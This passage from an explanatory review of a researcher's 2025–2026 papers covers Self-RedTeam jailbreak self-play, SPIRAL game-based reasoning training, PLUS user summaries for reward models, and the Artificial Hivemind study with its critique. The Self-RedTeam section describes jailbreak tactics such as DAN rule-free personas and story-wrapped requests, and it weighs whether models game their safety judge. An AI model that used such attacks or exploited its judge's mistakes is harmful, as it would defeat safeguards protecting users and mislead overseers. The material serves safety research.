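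The fairest comparison is between the two methods that include ordinary examples. Liu, Jiang and colleagues calculate that self-play improved safety by a further 17% on the 14B model. Self-play was clearly better on WildJailbreak's disguised prompts for all five models. On DAN, however, a set of prompts that tell a model to adopt a persona without rules, defender-only training did as well or slightly better for all four models with standard safety training. WildJailbreak also supplied the seeds for training, so self-play may help most with attacks similar to those it generates in training.

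The defender-only models appear to have trained on the plain seeds, without any rewritten attacks, so some of self-play's advantage could come simply from seeing disguised prompts rather than from an attacker that keeps adapting. Training a defender on a large fixed set of disguised prompts would help separate the two effects.

The team also compared Self-RedTeam with two existing defences. Latent adversarial training, which perturbs a model's internal activations during training, made Llama very hard to attack, but the model answered only 0.4% of XSTest's harmless questions. Circuit breakers, which disrupt a model's internal processing when harmful content begins to form, barely helped the 7B Qwen model. On Llama, they resisted DAN and HarmBench's disguised attacks better than Self-RedTeam and preserved general answers better, but Self-RedTeam was stronger against WildJailbreak and plain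 harmful prompts.

### More varied attacks

There is stronger evidence that training against a changing defender produces more varied attacks. The team took about 250 attacks each from a self-play model and an attacker trained against a fixed defender, and had GPT-4o assign each attack to one of 35 known tactics. The attacker trained against a fixed defender used one tactic, wrapping the request in a detailed story, 86.3% of the time, while no tactic accounted for more than 29.8% of the self-play attacks.

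A single number can summarize such a spread. If p is the share of attacks that use a given tactic, the entropy is

H = −Σ p × log₂ p

and 2 to the power H gives the effective number of tactics. Four tactics used equally often would give exactly 4. Self-play scored 4.6 and the attacker with a fixed target 1.9. Since both started from the same seeds, the difference is unlikely to come from the subjects of the prompts.

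The paper also argues that the attacks are new to the model. The abliterated Llama's perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a text is under the model, was 24.74 for attacks from Self-RedTeam and 8.62 for those it generated before training. This evidence is weaker because clumsy or strange wording also raises perplexity.

### Has the model only learned to please its judge?

WildGuard supplies the training rewards and also scores several of the tests. A model could exploit WildGuard's mistakes, and its scores would rise without its answers becoming safer. Liu, Jiang and colleagues give three replies:

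- They trained the 7B Qwen model with a different judge, Qwen3Guard, and tested it with WildGuard. It did better than the WildGuard-trained version on 8 of 11 measures. Overfitting to the training judge should have had the opposite effect.
- Other models judged the adaptive attacks. GPT-4o scored X-Teaming, and a classifier from the HarmBench project scored PAIR and AutoDAN. Success rates still fell.
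- Four of the benchmarks come with their own labels, and the paper reports improvement on all of them.

The adaptive attacks are the best evidence, since neither scoring model took part in training, but they also include the smallest gains, on X-Teaming. The change of judge is useful too, though two moderation models may miss the same things. The last reply is less convincing because the labels identify which prompts a model should refuse, but software must still decide whether an answer is a refusal. Llama is also an exception to the reported improvement on one of the four, StrongREJECT, where its score fell from 97.1% to 95.8%.

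### One model or two

Sharing one model between the attacker and defender roles saves memory, and Liu, Jiang and colleagues also wanted to see whether a model could correct its own blind spots. But the roles can interfere with each other. When Llama played the attacker, it refused to write 25.3% of the attacks, though it still improved as a defender. The Qwen models refused about 0.1% or fewer, so the team attributes the problem to Llama's existing caution rather than to the method.

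Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* that one model should not serve as both attacker and defender, because a model that can write harmful attacks when suitably prompted is unsafe as a defender. Liu, Jiang and colleagues partly concede the risk, since they recommend extra safeguards and controlled access for any models they release. Paulus and colleagues' method, AdvGame, trains separate attacker and defender models. Its judge picks the better of two answers instead of labelling each one, because language models compare answers more reliably than they score them.

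AdvGame also abandons the zero-sum game. Paulus and colleagues object that if the attacker wins whenever the defender does badly, it can win by provoking gibberish, which is neither a helpful answer nor a good refusal. This objection probably applies less to Self-RedTeam, whose judge checks for harmful content and refusals, since gibberish is unlikely to count as either. With Self-RedTeam as a baseline, Paulus and colleagues report that AdvGame made the 7B Qwen model noticeably safer without making it less useful. But AdvGame changes the models, the rewards and the judging together, so it is unclear from this result whether sharing one model between attacker and defender is the problem. In *Be Your Own Red Teamer*, Wang, Wang and colleagues also have one model both attack and defend.

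*The Alignment Waltz* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes WaltzRL, a method in which the two models cooperate. One answers the user, and the other checks the answer and suggests changes if it is unsafe or needlessly refuses. The checker earns reward when its advice improves the answer. WaltzRL cut unsafe answers on WildJailbreak from 39.0% to 4.6%, and over-refusal on another benchmark from 45.3% to 9.9%. The starting point was different, so these figures are not directly comparable with Self-RedTeam's. WaltzRL keeps both models running after training, so an attacker has to fool both, but the developer has to pay for a second model, which Self-RedTeam does not need.

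## Joint papers since 2025 and present position

Liu contributed to three other 2025 papers without leading them. Jaques is the last author of two of them, and Liwei Jiang, joint first author of the Self-RedTeam paper, led the third.

### SPIRAL: learning to reason from games

Self-RedTeam uses self-play to make a model safer, while *SPIRAL* (Bo Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses it to make models better at reasoning. Mickel Liu is seventh of the paper's twelve authors. Bo Liu, a different person, is one of four joint first authors. The paper came out in June 2025, and the figures here are from the March 2026 revision.

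Developers often improve a model's reasoning by training it on problems with known answers, which people must first collect. Games don't require this collection because their rules determine the winner. The team used three text games: tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker (a simplified three-card poker) and Simple Negotiation, in which two players bargain. The model's instructions specify which side it is playing. At each turn, it writes out its reasoning and then its move. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0.

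The raw score is a noisy guide, because the two sides don't start equal. Moving first in tic-tac-toe is an advantage, for example. The team therefore kept a running average of past results, *b*, for each role in each game, and trained on the difference between the new result *R* and that average:

b(new) = α × b(old) + (1 − α) × R

A = R − b(new)

α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how slowly the average moves. Suppose the first player averages about +0.4 and the second about −0.4. A draw then counts as roughly −0.4 for the first player, who usually does better, and +0.4 for the second. A single average across both roles would stay near zero in a zero-sum game, so it could not make this adjustment.

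Without the separate averages, the model's written reasoning shrank from about 2,000 characters to almost nothing, and its average score on reasoning tests fell from 44% to 40%. With them, the reasoning settled at 1,300 to 1,500 characters and the score rose from 40% to 47%.

The table gives average scores on eight tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. "Imitation" means supervised training on 25,000 games played by a larger Qwen model.

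| Model | Before | Imitation | SPIRAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3 8B, base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker 8B, base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, instruction-trained | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek's distilled Qwen 7B, reasoning-trained | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

All five models improved, including Octothinker, which is derived from Llama, so the effect is not confined to the Qwen family. The size of the gain seems to depend more on a model's earlier training than on its family. The three base models, which had not yet had instruction training, gained 8 to 10.5 points, while the other two gained 2.0 and 1.4. On Llama, imitation beat SPIRAL on two of the mathematics tests.

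Some of the large gains may therefore come from base models learning to work through a question to a proper answer, which instruction training also teaches. The game results are consistent with this. SPIRAL raised a base model's average win rate against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash across six games from 18.7% to 59.5%, but an instruction-trained model won 57.6% without SPIRAL.

The choice of opponent also mattered. Training against a player that moved at random made the model collapse, so not just any reward would have helped. Training against a fixed model worked at first and then levelled off. Bo Liu and colleagues cite the self-play model's steady win rate of 50% to 52% against its own recent versions as a sign of continued learning. This is weak evidence compared with the reasoning scores, since a model that had stopped learning would also win about half its games against its earlier self.

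The model may not have needed all three games. Training on Kuhn poker alone raised the smaller Qwen model's score from 34.0 to 43.4, nearly the whole gain. To explain how a card game could help with mathematics, the team used GPT-4.1 to look for reasoning habits in transcripts from late in training. It found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the mathematics solutions, but expected-value calculations in 78% of the games and only 28% of the solutions. Some habits may therefore carry over better than others.

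Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *MARSHAL*, also report that self-play in strategic games improves reasoning outside them. When they put their trained agents into systems of several cooperating models, benchmark scores rose by 3.5% on average. This supports the general idea but doesn't repeat the SPIRAL experiment.

### Summaries of individual users

Ordinary RLHF fits one reward model to everybody's choices, so opposite preferences cancel out. Nam, Wan and colleagues (2025) instead give the reward model a short written description of each user, a method called Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS). Liu is third of six authors on the paper, which came out in July 2025 as *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* and appeared at ICLR 2026 as *Learning to summarize user information for personalized reinforcement learning from human feedback*.

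Two models learn together:

1. A language model, the summarizer, reads a user's past conversations and writes a summary, *z*.
2. The reward model reads *z* along with two new answers and learns to score the user's choice higher, as in ordinary RLHF.
3. The summarizer earns more reward the more probability the reward model gave to the user's actual choice.

The formula is the one from Safe RLHF's reward model with the summary added:

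P(B preferred to A, given z) = σ( R(B, z) − R(A, z) )

If the user chose B, the summarizer's reward is the natural logarithm of this probability. A useless summary that leaves the probability at 50% gets −0.69, and one that raises it to 90% gets −0.11. The training includes no description of what a good summary looks like. In one test with cat lovers and dog lovers, an untrained summarizer wrote that the user liked short, factual information, while the trained one wrote that the user wanted to know about cats and not dogs.

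The table shows the percentage of users' choices that small reward models predicted correctly. The last two columns use UltraFeedback, a collection of rated answers, with artificial users who each favor particular qualities, such as honesty or helpfulness.

| What the reward model knows about the user | Cat or dog lovers | Two kinds of user | Four kinds of user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (one shared model) | 44.2 | 58.1 | 53.5 |
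| Full past conversations | 100 | 59.6 | 57.2 |
| Summary from an untrained summarizer | 96.2 | 59.9 | 56.9 |
| Summary from PLUS | 99.8 | 69.4 | 62.1 |
| The user's true preferences | 100 | 69.1 | 70.6 |

The shared model does no better than chance on the cats and dogs test, as expected. That test is easy for any method that knows something about the user, so the UltraFeedback results are more informative. With two kinds of user, a PLUS summary was as useful as knowing the true preferences. With four, it closed half the gap. The abstract's figure of up to 77% improvement doesn't match these accuracies, because going from 44.2% to 99.8% is a gain of 56 points, or 126% in relative terms.

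PLUS also performed best on new subjects. After training on cats and dogs, PLUS was right 93.7% of the time when tested on people who liked birds or rabbits, compared with 72.5% for a reward model given the full conversations.

Training the summarizer and the reward model together also helped, but more with two kinds of user than with four. With two kinds, a reward model that learned from GPT-4o's summaries reached 59.3%, while one of the same size trained alongside its own summarizer reached 69.9%. With four kinds, the figures were 60.8% and 62.5%.

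Real people's choices were much harder to predict. The team tested PLUS on PRISM, which the project page, *Preference Learning Using Summarization (PLUS)*, describes as a dataset of conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with language models. For people whose earlier conversations were in the training data, PLUS predicted 62.9% of choices, compared with 59.8% for the shared model. PLUS and the other personalized methods did poorly for people who were not in the training data.

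Nam and colleagues nevertheless report that GPT-4o's answers to unseen PRISM users won 72% of comparisons when it was given the users' PLUS summaries, against 28% for its default answers. Another reward model judged the answers, using what the users had said they wanted in a survey. So the summaries probably capture people's stated preferences, but the users themselves never compared the answers.

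Users can read a written summary, unlike a list of numbers, and might be allowed to correct it. But the summary also stores private information about them, and Nam and colleagues recommend removing sensitive details before training.

### Artificial Hivemind: how alike are the answers?

Liu is fourth of ten authors on *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, October 2025). The paper is about whether language models produce different answers in the first place, while PLUS deals with people who want different answers.

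Its dataset, Infinity-Chat, has 26,070 questions with no single right answer, such as requests for a story or a slogan. The team drew them from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and used GPT-4o to pick out the open-ended ones. The team then had 25 models answer 100 of the questions 50 times each, and looked for repetition within each model's answers and similarity between different models' answers.

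To measure similarity, a program converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, that reflects its meaning. The similarity of two embeddings *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (a · b) / ( |a| × |b| )

A score of 1 means the two vectors point the same way. Answers to unrelated questions mostly scored between 0.1 and 0.2. When one model answered the same question repeatedly, the average score exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Averages between different models ran from 0.71 to 0.82, with DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o at 0.81. Two Qwen models wrote the same motto word for word for a page about wealth and self-help, though this is less striking because both come from the same company.

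The dataset also has 31,250 human judgements, with 25 people rating each answer or comparing each pair. Reward models' scores agreed less with people's average ratings when the answers were about equally good, or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues conclude that reward models handle legitimate differences in taste badly. But some of the drop among equally good answers would occur with any judge, because those answers differ less in quality.

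In September 2026, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues published a detailed criticism, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* They reproduced the basic measurement with 15 other models, getting an average within-model similarity of 0.805, but they dispute what it means.

Their most important objection is to the use of answers to unrelated questions as the baseline. Two answers to the same question share a topic, a format and much of their vocabulary, so they will look alike even if their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues took pairs of answers to the same question that expressed different ideas and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, with between 20% and 32% of pairs exceeding 0.8. Jiang and colleagues had found that 61.2% of same-question pairs exceeded 0.8, even with a sampling method meant to increase variety. That is two to three times the rate for different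 ideas, so the excess is real, but it is much smaller than the comparison with unrelated questions suggests.

Schaeffer and colleagues also challenged the paper's best-known example, in which 25 models wrote metaphors about time and the answers seemed to form two groups, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They labelled 2,150 answers from 43 of the original models and found the river in 90.2% of them and weaving in only 3.3%. The description of two groups was therefore wrong, but answers dominated by one metaphor are hardly more varied than answers split between two. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated.

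People may not do better, since the river is one of the oldest human metaphors for time, but neither team has a usable set of human answers to compare yet. Schaeffer and colleagues tried a small pilot, but suspected that language models had written most of their paid participants' answers.

Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues dispute the remedy. They quote a version of the paper that calls for changes to how developers train models, and object that rewording a prompt already helps. Asking the model to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, cut the share of the most common idea from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so rewording is a partial fix at best. Another version of the paper, with softer wording, presents training as one part of a broader approach and the unrelated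 questions as giving only a sense of scale.

### Present position

In the latest available records, Liu was still a doctoral student at the University of Washington and also had a visiting post at Meta. The best evidence for the post is a March 2026 copy of Liu's Stackforce profile, which lists Liu as a visiting researcher at Meta Superintelligence Labs, the company's main AI division, in Seattle since September 2025. Liu held the post alongside the research assistantship at Washington. It was Liu's second post at a company that develops language models, after an internship at Baichuan that the profile dates from June to October 2023.

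A copy of Liu's Bluesky profile from October 2025 partly supports this. It read "Incoming @ Meta FAIR". FAIR is Meta's research laboratory, which had become part of Superintelligence Labs that summer. "Incoming" suggests that Liu had not started yet, so either the profile was out of date or the September start date is slightly too early. A September 2025 copy of Liu's homepage does not mention Meta, but it also leaves out all of Liu's 2025 papers.

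The March 2026 revision of SPIRAL and the ICML 2026 version of the Self-RedTeam paper both list the University of Washington as Liu's only affiliation. Liu could also have held a post at Meta, since both projects began before September 2025. It is unclear whether Liu was still at Meta after March 2026.

As of January 2026, Liu's CSAuthors bibliography also includes *AllReduce Scheduling with Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, from March 2025. AllReduce combines results from many processors and gives each one the total, and developers rely on it to train large models across many chips. Almost all of Liu's other work since 2023 is about language models. The Stackforce profile gives January 2029 as the end date of the doctorate.
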